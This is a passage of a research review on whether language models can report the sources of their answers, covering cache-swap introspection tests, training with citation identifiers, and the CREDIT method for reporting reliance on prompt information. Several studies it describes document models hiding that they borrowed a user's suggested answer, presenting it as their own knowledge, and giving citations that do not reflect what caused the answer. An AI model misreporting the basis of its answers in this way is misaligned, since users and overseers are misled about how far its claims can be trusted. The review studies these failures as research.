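A later experiment used the cache to test for stored intentions in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave the model open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. They sometimes wrote the start of its answer, such as "Haggis is", and asked the model at the end whether someone had done so. They then replaced the cache for the open-ended request with the cache from a specific request, such as to describe haggis.

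This swap reversed the model's reports. In all eight subject areas, when the model had chosen its own topic, the new cache could make it report that its answer had been prefilled. Several moments for the swap were tested, and the first token of the answer worked in five of the eight areas. In the five areas where the model reliably detected short prefills, the swap had the opposite effect, lowering the probability it gave to "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the other four.

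The swap worked even after the answer, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that it compares its answer with an intention stored at the user's words. But the swap also replaced the request. A model that only checked whether its answer fitted the request would object to an answer about sushi after a request to describe haggis, and accept one about haggis. The transplants in *Context or Knowledge* avoid this problem because the question was the same in both runs.

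Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models continue their own text with much more certainty than text by other models. Llama's verdict didn't appear to use this difference. Applying only the part of the swap along the directions for surprise and uncertainty didn't change the verdict, while applying the rest had the full effect. A model's activations can therefore contain a signal that distinguishes its own text, even though its report relies on something else.

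### Judging by style and formatting

More capable models also rely on clues that anyone could see in the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice inserted text when their activations haven't been altered. They asked about small preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. Then they inserted text arguing for the other option, presented as the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 said the text wasn't its own in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where they put it, and never disowned text it had written. Different prompting raised the rate to 95% for inserted reasoning.

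A mismatch in style had the most effect on whether models disowned the text. In longer tasks, formatting mattered too. The evaluation software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its verdict. Removing them substantially changed how often it disowned the messages. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a programming attempt as their own if it had succeeded. The models were judging where the text plausibly came from, and they were sometimes right.

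### Classifiers that see only the input

If such clues are available, a correct report is weak evidence that a model has monitored anything inside itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise this objection against several claims of self-monitoring in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They argue that a test of introspection has to require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using only the input. In practice, this means a classifier without access to the model's internal processing shouldn't do as well as the model. It can't mean that the activations contain something absent from the text, because the text and the weights together determine the activations completely.

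One experiment they re-examined, by Ji-An and colleagues in 2025, used sentences describing everyday actions, some of them unethical. The researchers measured Llama 3.1 8B's activations along a chosen direction for each sentence and sorted the sentences into two groups by the result. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and had it predict the labels of new ones. It did better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

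Singh and colleagues found that when the chosen direction was the one along which the activations varied most, a simple classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, using only the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The model therefore didn't need to consult its activations to predict those labels.

Another version of the experiment used a probe for unethical actions, so the model could succeed just by recognizing such actions. To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still measured a definite direction in the activations, which a model with access to them could in principle report. But accuracy fell close to what the model would get by always giving the more common label. Results were similar for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

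The shuffled labels are a strong test of general access to activations, but perhaps too demanding a test of access to a source. A model probably doesn't use a direction fitted to random labels, so it might be unable to report that direction and still be able to report one it does use, such as the trace in *Context or Knowledge*.

Singh and colleagues' other re-examination is closer to source reports. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models claims that contradicted their stored knowledge, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted each measurement into three levels, and had the models predict the levels from labelled examples. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the subject and the false answer, "France" and "Rome", without the prompt that contained the conflict. These are the percentages correct:

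| Method | Llama 3 70B, stored answer | Llama 3 70B, context answer | Gemma 3 27B, stored answer | Gemma 3 27B, context answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Classifier with two names | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Always the most common level | 42 | 57 | 42 | 57 |

The classifier matched or beat the models in every column. For the context answer, both models also did worse than always giving the most common level, though their examples contained equal numbers of each level and so did not show which was most common. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely on how often the names appear in text, which would raise the problem of fame again.

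### Which results the objection touches

The objection applies to any test where the text reveals the answer. This includes the word-pair test, where the transcript shows who supplied each word, and the ordinary trials of the inserted-word experiment, where anyone can see that "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a painting. It also includes the unedited runs in *Context or Knowledge*. In those runs, a classifier that checked whether the document stated the answer would predict the models' reports perfectly, so the reports' agreement with the expected source is not evidence of monitoring.

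The intervention experiments are much less vulnerable to the objection that a model could infer the source from the text alone. A classifier that saw only the text would give the same result before and after a cache transplant, while the model's report changed every time. No reader of the text could tell whether Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the model's activations. The text alone also could not reveal when a model had learned an invented name, which the model was able to report.

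Singh and colleagues accept that injection experiments require privileged access, but they object that models reporting injected thoughts may only be detecting that something is unusual. To test this, they told four open models things like "You are obsessed with" a concept and left the activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When it could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, it distinguished the two kinds of manipulation little better than chance, and none of the other models distinguished them reliably either.

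This weakens Lindsey's 20% result and the similar reports that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues obtained with images, although naming the right concept takes more than detecting that something is odd. It matters less for the result with the inserted word. Detecting a disturbance would not explain why a model accepts "bread" as its own word, and the injections of mismatched concepts tested whether a disturbance alone was enough.

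Singh and colleagues also require evidence that the model represents its own internal states as such, rather than merely reacting to them. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large, and it would often be right without monitoring anything. None of these experiments demonstrates introspection by this standard, and Singh and colleagues argue that no test of behaviour alone could.

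Source reports may not need to meet that standard. A model could give useful reports by judging sources from a trace in its cache, as people do from the features of a memory. But the trace has to match what the answer depended on, even when a different source seems more plausible. The cache experiments don't establish that it does, which is a reason to train models on labels made by changing a possible source and seeing whether the answer changes.

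## Training models to name the data a claim came from

Developers can also attach an identifier, such as a title or a code, to each training document and train the model to give the source's identifier with its answer. For example, if a user asks where Marta Lindqvist was born, the model should answer "Uppsala" and name the biography it learned this from, without searching for anything.

### Following one biography through training

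Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each containing random facts about two to four invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname. A biography of Lindqvist that also mentioned a Berg and a Nyström might have the identifier "lin-ber-nys".

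They took the finished model and trained it further in two stages. In the first stage, the model learned to predict all the documents token by token, including the identifiers. In the second, it practised answering questions about half of the documents and citing them. For a question $z$ with the answer $r$ and the identifier $c$, this training increases

$$\log P(r \mid z) + \log P(c \mid z, r).$$

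Lindqvist's biography would be in the other half, which was left out of the practice questions and used for the test. To cite the biography correctly, the model must have linked the fact to the identifier in the first stage and then learned from the other documents how to use such links.

The result depended on where the identifier was:

- At the start of the document, it made the answers much less accurate, and the citations were poor too.
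- At the end, it left the answers accurate, but the citations were still poor. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to produce the identifier after a whole document, whereas the test gave it only one fact.
- After every sentence, it worked. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those. But this added about 80% more tokens to the training text and harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text the most.
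- At the end, it also worked if the model learned to recite the rest of the document between the answer and the identifier. This did less harm but made the replies longer.

The model could choose only existing identifiers, so it couldn't invent a document. It also had to cite a document after every answer, even a guess.

Since the identifiers contain parts of surnames, the model might have inferred them from the question. But by a rough calculation, a surname only narrows the choice to about 500 documents, so it can't fully explain the result. The model still got 39.8% right with random eight-digit codes, which contain no such hint. It may have linked some codes to people rather than to facts, though. Each person has six facts and appears in at most six documents, so a model that knew only which documents mention a person would guess right at least one time in six.

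This is also an unusually easy case for honest citation. Each fact is random and appears in only one document, so a model that answers correctly almost certainly learned the answer there. A correct citation therefore names the real source, however the model chose it. With ordinary text, a model can cite a document that states the answer but have learned it from a different one.

### Where the link can break

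| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the biography | The model links "born in Uppsala" to "lin-ber-nys" | It learns the fact but not the link |
| Practising on other documents | It learns to name the document it got an answer from | It learns to name a document that fits the question |
| Answering | It recalls the birthplace from the biography | It infers the birthplace from her school and her father's job |
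| Citing | The identifier depends on how it got the answer | It chooses the identifier from the question and the finished answer |

A failure at the first step should produce wrong citations, which a test will catch. After any of the other failures, the citation can still look correct, because the biography does give her birthplace as Uppsala. The training doesn't penalize these failures either, because the second term of the formula rewards the identifier that belongs with the question and answer, however the model arrived at the answer.

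### Real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, found that simply attaching identifiers works badly on real documents. They used about 392 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, with titles as the identifiers. A language model wrote new titles where the originals were missing, poor or duplicated. Putting the title at the end of each passage or after each fact barely helped. A question about a real document rarely repeats the document's wording, and its answer may combine several passages.

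The Active Indexing method adds exercises that another language model writes from the documents. Some exercises go from the source to the fact, for example by asking what a document with a given title says about Lindqvist's birthplace. Others go from facts to sources. For these, the model writing the exercises receives passages from two to four related documents and writes a question that requires combining them, with an answer that cites a title for each claim. The exercises came to 2.75 billion tokens, seven times as many as the documents.

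These are the percentages of citations that were correct for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Source of the questions | No further training on the documents | Title at the end | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counts as correct if the document supports the claim. For the other two types of document, the citation must name the document the question came from. A version with 14 billion weights did better, with 31% to 41% correct. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly but got no citations right for web pages or papers. The comparison is hardly fair, because GPT-4.1 had not been trained on these identifiers and could write any title.

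The exercises reword the facts and also give the model practice in using the titles. When Huang and colleagues trained a model on varied restatements without that practice, its citations improved less. Repeating the original documents more often raised the model's accuracy at matching a whole document to its title from 27% to 75%, but its accuracy at citing a document for its own answer went from 8% to 6%.

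Huang and colleagues measured how training only on the invented documents affected general ability. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 56.0% to 50.5%. Training on the same documents without titles lowered it to 50.8%, so the loss seems to come from the narrow training text rather than from the titles.

The exercises can also teach false citations. One published example cites a document about the film director Jack Arnold when it places the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* in the 1950s, but the series ran in the 1970s. According to another answer in the same example, the document gives no year for Arnold's work on the series, so the exercise writer probably made up the date.

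### Topics and sources

A model might cite well by picking the title that best fits the question. To test this, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles of the invented documents by how similar they were to each question and its answer. When the correct title was among the most similar, 56% of citations were correct. In the hardest group, where an average of about 760 titles were more similar than the correct one, 40% were still correct. The model had therefore learned links between claims and documents that it couldn't have guessed from the titles.

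But those may still be links between topics and titles. In a preliminary experiment on TriviaQA, a small Llama 3 model with no further training on the articles named the right Wikipedia article for about 60% of the questions but answered only 35% correctly. Wikipedia titles are mostly names of people and things, so a model can often name the article that contains the answer even when it can't give the answer.

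Another result suggests that a citation needn't reflect how the model got the answer. When researchers gave the model a question about an invented document together with the correct answer, it named the right document 66% of the time. When it had to answer the question itself, its accuracy in naming the document fell to 54%. The model can therefore find a document for an answer it didn't produce, which is useful but closer to searching than to reporting where an answer came from.

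In some errors, the model also seems to have chosen a document by its topic. Asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to digital technology, it cited *Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure*, which didn't support its answer. In another case, it gave a good explanation of why online communities decline as they grow, but repeatedly cited a document about the far right in Canada.

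Models may take similar shortcuts when the documents are in the context. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to find which parts of the model determine whether it adds a citation. They conclude that these decisions rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same people or things appear in both the document and the answer.

### Tags for whole datasets

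Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, used one tag for each dataset instead of one for each document. They wanted to help developers find which dataset taught a model to behave badly. The model trains on each example in two forms, first as an ordinary question and answer, and then with a special debugging token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. This is meant to make the tags appear only when a developer asks for them.

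Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B were trained on five datasets covering invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous science. On new questions from these datasets, both models gave the right source tag about 96% of the time.

However, the datasets differ so much that a separate classifier with one billion weights, given only the answer, chose the right dataset 98% to 99% of the time. The models could therefore get these scores by recognizing the subject or style of the answer.

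Mo and colleagues ran several tests to address this, but each leaves a simpler explanation open:

- They turned questions from two datasets into multiple choice, so that the answer was a single letter. The models still gave the right tags, while the outside methods did much worse. But those methods saw only the letter, and the models also saw the question. A fairer comparison would show the classifier the question too.
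- They wrote new questions about the invented authors, worded differently and sometimes combining several facts. Both models gave the right tag every time. But all of these questions had the same correct tag, so a model that used it for every question about an author would also score 100%.
- They replaced the single tag for the invented authors with 199 tags, one for each author, and the models still did well. A question that names an author largely gives away the tag, though.

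Other test questions needed facts from two separately tagged sources. The models answered each question ten times, and for over 99% of the questions, both correct tags appeared somewhere in the ten attempts. Extra, wrong tags didn't count against them. Only 30% of Llama's answers and 21% of Qwen's were correct, so the models could usually name a question's sources even when they got the answer wrong. This again suggests the tags depend on the subject of the question.

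None of these tests covered a fact that was in two of the datasets or in none of them. The models had no tag for "none of these" and had learned to tag every answer in debugging mode, so they would presumably also tag a fact from outside the datasets, such as "Oslo is in Norway". A harder test would split similar facts between two tags at random, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did when they trained a model to report the stage at which it had learned a name.

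On MMLU, an exam in many subjects, Llama's score fell from 58.6% to 52.1% and Qwen's from 70.1% to 68.7%. Mo and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, not with models given the same training without tags, so it isn't clear how much of the loss the tags caused.

### A supporting document and a cause

A document supports an answer if it states or implies the answer. It is a cause of the answer if the model would have answered differently, or less confidently, without training on it. Citation accuracy scores measure whether the model named a document that supports the answer, or the document it was expected to name, but a source report is a claim about what caused the answer.

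Huang and colleagues' results give a hint of how far apart the two can be. On questions about scientific papers, Qwen2.5 7B scored 65.9 out of 100 for accuracy without any further training on the papers, and 66.6 after Active Indexing. Yet the share of correct citations rose from 0.6% to 32.6%. The model had learned to cite papers whose labelled copies had done little to improve its answers. (It may have read some of the same papers in its original training. A citation could then name the right paper, although the model had learned the fact before it learned the label.)

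The Active Indexing paper argues that its method makes the document that supports a claim more likely to be the one that caused the model to make it, because the model learns each fact along with the document's identifier. This may be true of facts that are new to the model, but the paper doesn't test it by leaving documents out of the training data.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, directly compared text that states a fact with text estimated to influence the model's answer, using a model with eight billion weights. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Sentences that stated the fact raised it by an average of 0.52 percentage points. Sentences selected by an influence estimate, many of which didn't state the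 fact, raised it by 0.90 points.

Some of the influential passages look like evidence for an inference or a guess. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one influential passage said he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential passage was about a professor in California who was also called Alemayehu. The model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", perhaps by guessing from the name. A citation to an obituary of Shumye would support that answer but wouldn't explain why the model gave it.

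One weakness of the measurement is that it shows the effect of training on a passage again. If the model has already learned all it can from a sentence, more training on it will have little effect, even if the sentence was essential the first time. Chang and colleagues also found that the influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in today's larger models.

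Removing the passages and retraining avoids this weakness. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small GPT-2-type models in *Under the Influence*. They removed every training example they could identify as containing a certain fact or grammatical pattern, then trained a second model on the rest. They looked at cases where the first model preferred the correct answer to every alternative and the second didn't, which shows that the removed examples mattered. Even in these cases, the examples ranked highest by influence estimates were usually relevant but didn't always contain the fact or pattern.

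None of the three studies that trained models to cite tested whether a model would make the same claim if the cited document were removed from its training data. If a copy of the model trained without Lindqvist's biography answered "Uppsala" just as confidently, citing the biography would be misleading about where the claim came from, even if the biography were useful further reading.

### Facts with many sources, or none

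Developers have to add identifiers before or during training. Khalifa et al. and Huang et al. added them to finished models, but only by training those models further on the labelled documents. Whatever a model learned earlier has no identifier. If the model then learns to cite labelled documents, it may cite one for a fact it had learned before that training.

Developers can label all of a model's training data from the start. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put before each training example a short description that included the type of content, the language and the source. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) attached web addresses to the documents they used to train a model with 1.5 billion weights. The addresses did not lower the model's average score on nine benchmarks, which was 46.7 without them, 46.8 with the address after the document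 and 47.7 with it before.

But these labels were meant to make training more efficient, and the experiments didn't test citation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that topic labels written by a model worked about as well as web addresses, so a label can help training without identifying a source. Going by Huang and colleagues' results, citation would also need exercises, and writing an additional seven times as much text would be very expensive for a training text of trillions of tokens. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. This would cost less, but it would leave even more facts without an identifier, giving the model more chances to credit Wikipedia with something it learned elsewhere.

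Khalifa and colleagues' method assumes one document per fact, but most well-known facts appear in many documents. When they copied facts into several other documents, the model's answers improved but its citations didn't. The citations improved only when they trained the model on several versions of the same document with the sentences in a different order. Huang and colleagues found that 7% of answers about invented documents came with a citation that supported the answer but wasn't the expected one. For a fact that a thousand documents state, the most accurate report might be that the fact is common in the training text, with the cited document as an example. Mo and colleagues acknowledge it is an open question whether their tags would work with millions of overlapping sources.

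An inferred claim may have no document that states it. If the model worked out Lindqvist's birthplace from one document about her father's job and another about her school, an honest report would name both and say that the model inferred the birthplace. Active Indexing includes practice in combining documents, but each claim in the answer needs a document that supports it. Under Huang and colleagues' scoring for long answers, a citation is correct only if a passage in the cited document is enough to establish the claim. Neither document is enough to establish the birthplace, so the honest report would get no credit. A citation to a biography that gives her birthplace would count as correct, even if the biography played no part in the model's answer.

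## Training models to say what an answer relied on

A model can learn to cite the right document without learning to report what its answer depended on. To teach the second skill directly, researchers need training examples that record what each answer depended on. They have either had another model write these examples or created them by removing a piece of information and checking whether the answer changes.

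### Markers that another model writes

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, trained small models to begin each step of a written solution with a marker for either memory or reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Given each question and its correct answer, it planned the steps to that answer and marked each one as needing factual knowledge or reasoning. It also turned each memory step into a question, which a second copy of GPT-4o answered to supply the step's text. For the question of whether mixed martial arts comes entirely from the games in the Roman Colosseum, GPT-4o wrote three memory steps about the sport and the games, then two reasoning steps comparing them.

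This training made the models more accurate. As a check, the researchers also trained versions with the markers shuffled among the steps. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent correct on three sets of questions:

| Training | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 75.4 | 79.8 |
| Steps with shuffled markers | 75.9 | 79.5 | 84.0 |
| Steps with GPT-4o's markers | 78.0 | 82.3 | 86.6 |

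Most of the improvement remains when the markers are shuffled, so it probably comes from GPT-4o's worked steps or from having markers at all. In the older Llama 2 7B, shuffling lowered the score by 6 to 8 points, so putting the right marker on a step can help a model solve problems.

The marker doesn't necessarily show where the step came from. GPT-4o judged what each step needed, and nobody examined how the smaller model would produce it. Since GPT-4o also supplied the facts, the training could teach a small model to put the memory marker before a fact it had never stored. The researchers' test of the markers also checked only what the steps contained. GPT-4o-mini read the trained model's steps and judged whether those marked as memory contained factual knowledge (89% to 94% did) and whether those marked as reasoning contained reasoning (71% to 78% did). If a model guessed Marta Lindqvist's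 birthplace from her surname and stated it as fact, a memory marker on that step would pass the test.

The markers don't even follow style consistently. In one published example, a step marked as reasoning contains the story of Jesus turning water into wine, which a model could hardly have worked out by reasoning.

### Labels from removing information

Researchers can label what an answer relied on by removing information from the input and measuring the effect, so the label doesn't depend on how the answer reads. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) erased words from a text to estimate which one most influenced a model's classification, then trained the model to name it. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues applied the idea to whole sources with a method called CREDIT.

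Their prompts contain a question and a piece of information that points to a known answer. The model has to end its reply with a line that starts "RELIED ON" and names any supplied information its answer depends on, or says "none" if it answered from its own knowledge. To find out what the line should say, the researchers ask the same question four more times without the information. Let $a_s$ be the answer the information points to, and $c$ the number of those four answers that match it. The label is

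$$\begin{cases} \text{influential} & \text{if the original answer is } a_s \text{ and } c \le 1, \\ \text{non-influential} & \text{if the original answer is not } a_s \text{, or } c \ge 3, \\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One of their test questions asks which character Patrick Duffy played in the television series *Dallas*. With Qwen3-8B, the procedure goes like this:

1. The user suggests J.R. Ewing, which is wrong, and the model answers "J.R. Ewing".
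2. The researchers remove the suggestion and ask four more times. The model answers "Bobby Ewing" every time, so $c = 0$.
3. The suggestion is therefore influential, and the correct last line names the user's suggested answer.
4. If this were a training question, the researchers would replace the model's last line with the correct one, which also states that the model would not have given the answer without the suggestion. They would leave its reasoning and answer alone, mistakes included.

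Training then makes the corrected reply more probable. For a question $q$ with information $s$, it lowers

$$L = -\log p(r, a, t^{*} \mid q, s),$$

where $r$ is the model's own reasoning, $a$ its own answer and $t^{*}$ the corrected line. Because the labels come from the model's own behaviour, each model needs its own set. Qwen3-8B trained on about 27,500 examples. The other models were Qwen3-14B and two models of seven and eight billion weights that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

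### What the models learned

Zhou and colleagues scored the reports by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model credits information that was influential and how often it leaves out information that was not. A model that credits everything, credits nothing or answers at random scores 0.50.

Training raised the four models' scores on user suggestions from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. That test had only 105 questions, but the three main models still scored 0.79 to 0.81 on a larger set of 1,708. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which received the instruction but no training, scored 0.50 to 0.66 on the larger set. Having to give a source didn't make the source accurate, as with the obligatory verb endings in Turkish. Claude Opus 5.5 credited the suggestion in 10% of the cases where the suggestion had changed its answer, and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it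 also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

The labels mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced the last line of each training example with the last line of another, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50. The placement of the acknowledgement also mattered. A version that learned to mention influential suggestions in its reasoning scored 0.74 on its reasoning but 0.50 on its final answer, which is the part the user reads.

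A simple rule can get much of the overall score, though. Crediting the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer on their own. Cases where the answer matches the suggestion are harder, and this rule necessarily performs at chance on them. After training, the three main models scored 0.69 to 0.82 on these cases.

Even these answers leave some clues in the text. A classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the model with an AUROC of 0.78, and adding the trained model's own report raised this to 0.87. The reports therefore contain information that this classifier missed. But the model may have learned to predict whether it could have answered without the suggestion, for example from how familiar the question seemed, rather than consulting a trace of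 how it had answered. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the reports are accurate, not that the model is introspecting.

### Errors in both directions

Even after CREDIT training, Qwen3-8B failed to disclose that it had borrowed its *Dallas* answer. It accepted J.R. Ewing but ended its response with "none". The researchers examined 50 such omissions and found that in 32 of them, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge.

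The model also made the opposite error, a false attribution, when a user correctly suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. Without the suggestion, the model gave that answer all four times, so its last line should have been "none". Instead, it credited the user and said it would not have given the answer otherwise, although its reasoning had correctly credited its own knowledge of the game. CREDIT corrects only the last line. After training, that line contradicted the reasoning in 26% of the replies whose reasoning included a draft of it, up from 2%.

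Nearly all false attributions credited information that agreed with the model's answer but hadn't influenced it. Across six types of information, Qwen3-8B wrongly credited 19% of the non-influential pieces that agreed with its answer and 0.4% of those that didn't. These errors were more common when the model was less sure of the answer on its own. When the information agreed with its answer, the model wrongly credited it 40% of the time if three of the four repeat answers matched, and 16% if all four did. Some of these may not be errors, because the labels describe what the model usually does, and in a particular case it may have relied on a suggestion it didn't usually need.

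### Seven types of information

The training used four types of information: a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, the output of a tool such as a web search, and another AI's answer. Three more appeared only in tests: a supposedly verified answer in a tag beside the question, an answer key in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and a suggestion from a user who claimed to be a professor in the field.

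These are the balanced accuracies for Qwen3-8B:

| Type of information | Before training | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Retrieved passage | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Tag beside the question (new) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| System prompt (new) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
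| Claimed expertise (new) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

(The passages come from another benchmark and are longer and more varied than those in training. The range covers three training runs.)

As the middle column shows, a model trained only on user suggestions learned to credit the user or nobody, and got worse at reporting tool outputs. Training on four types of influence improved reports about two of the new types, the tag and claimed expertise, but rewording the prompts shrank those gains to 0.04 and 0.08. Reports about the system prompt hardly improved. When the system prompt contained a plain note stating the answer, the trained model nearly always followed the note but credited it in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer.

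If the model had learned a general habit of checking what its answer depended on, it should have handled the system prompt too. It seems to have learned something narrower than that habit but broader than a list of phrases to credit.

### Labels that go out of date

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used the same kind of label as a reward. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's decision changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model decides this was to be helpful. When they insert "secretly" before "stays late", the model decides it was to take credit. The model's explanation of its decision after the insertion earns a reward of 1 if it mentions a word that changed the decision or omits a word that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

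They also trained models directly on the labels, to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between these answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54. But when asked to explain a decision, the same model still left out the words it could now identify. Rewarding the explanations themselves brought their correlation with the truth to 0.54 as well. Models therefore seem to need separate training to detect an influence and to disclose it unprompted. The training transferred poorly to a different kind of influence. Llama trained on inserted words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints about what the user believed, and Qwen3-8B showed no such transfer.

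Cheah and colleagues point out a flaw in their set-up that affects any training of this sort. They computed the labels once, from the model before training, but training changes the model, so a word that used to change its decision may no longer do so. Some of the apparent gain in honesty may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels.

A reward can also change what the model relies on. When Zhou and colleagues tried a similar reward, Qwen3-8B stayed near chance at reporting influence and increasingly answered questions correctly, which made "none" the correct report more often. About 79% of its attempts were non-influential anyway, so a model that never credited anyone could earn most of the reward. For CREDIT, they recomputed the labels from each trained model's new answers before testing it.

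### Knowledge that nobody can delete

Removing a suggestion from a prompt takes one edit and leaves the rest unchanged, and testing its effect takes a few extra answers. Removing a search result that an agent used ten steps ago is harder, because everything the agent has written since may depend on it.

For stored knowledge, there is no sentence to delete, and retraining a model without a fact means finding every document that states it. Researchers could instead edit the weights until the model stopped saying that Lindqvist was born in Uppsala. The edit might block the answer however the model reached it, so it wouldn't show whether the model had recalled the town or inferred it.

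*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to predict how changes to its activations or input affect its answer. In one experiment, the researchers replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. The copy got both right in 64% of new cases, compared with 5% before training and 54% for a Llama model with the same training. In a second experiment, the copy predicted how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect the answer, and was right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama. Qwen's advantage suggests that a model can learn to describe itself somewhat better than another model can, though the two models may also differ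 in how well they learn such tasks.

So labels from interventions can cover more than the prompt's influence. But Li and colleagues gave the copy the replacement activations and asked what effect those activations would have, which is different from asking a model where its last answer came from. Their labels also don't separate recall from reconstruction. Neither do CREDIT's, which put every answer that didn't depend on the prompt's information under "none".

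The two-copy experiment proposed earlier would avoid the problem, because researchers would know which invented birthplaces each copy should recall and which it should infer. They could train a copy to report whether it recalled or inferred the birthplaces of some people, then test it on others. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

### Two sources that each suffice

Removing a source can also give a misleading label when another source states the same fact. Suppose a model knows nothing about Lindqvist, and the prompt contains an obituary and a search result that both say she was born in Uppsala. If researchers remove either one, the model can still get the town from the other, so its answer doesn't change. CREDIT's rule therefore labels both sources non-influential and makes "none" the correct report, even though the model got the town from the prompt.

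Now suppose instead that the obituary names the hospital where she was born and the search result names the hospital's town. Removing either one changes the answer, so the rule credits both. The probability of "Uppsala" might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| In the prompt | Each source states the birthplace | Each source gives half of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
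| Obituary only | 100% | 10% |
| Search result only | 100% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

One standard remedy, the Shapley value, averages a source's effect over the orders in which the sources could be added. With two sources, the obituary's share is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[(v_O - v_\varnothing) + (v_{OS} - v_S)\Big],$$

where $v$ is the probability of "Uppsala" with the obituary ($O$), the search result ($S$), both or neither. This gives the obituary 45 points in the first case, which is much better than nothing. But it also gives 45 points in the second, so the number can't tell the user whether either source was enough or both were necessary. An honest report would have to say which. To label it, researchers would need to test combinations of sources, and ten sources have 1,024 combinations.

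Zhou and colleagues say that combinations need to be tested, but in their prompts with several sources, the sources always gave conflicting answers, so this problem doesn't arise. With two conflicting sources, Qwen3-8B scored 0.64 before training and 0.75 after.

The same problem arises in their simplest case, because stored knowledge is also a source. In the Monopoly example, the model would have said 32 without the suggestion. It might also have said 32 without the knowledge, since a correct suggestion led Qwen3-8B to the right answer in 77% of the cases where it couldn't answer alone. Either source was probably enough, and the rule attributes the answer to the weights only because researchers can remove the suggestion but not the knowledge.

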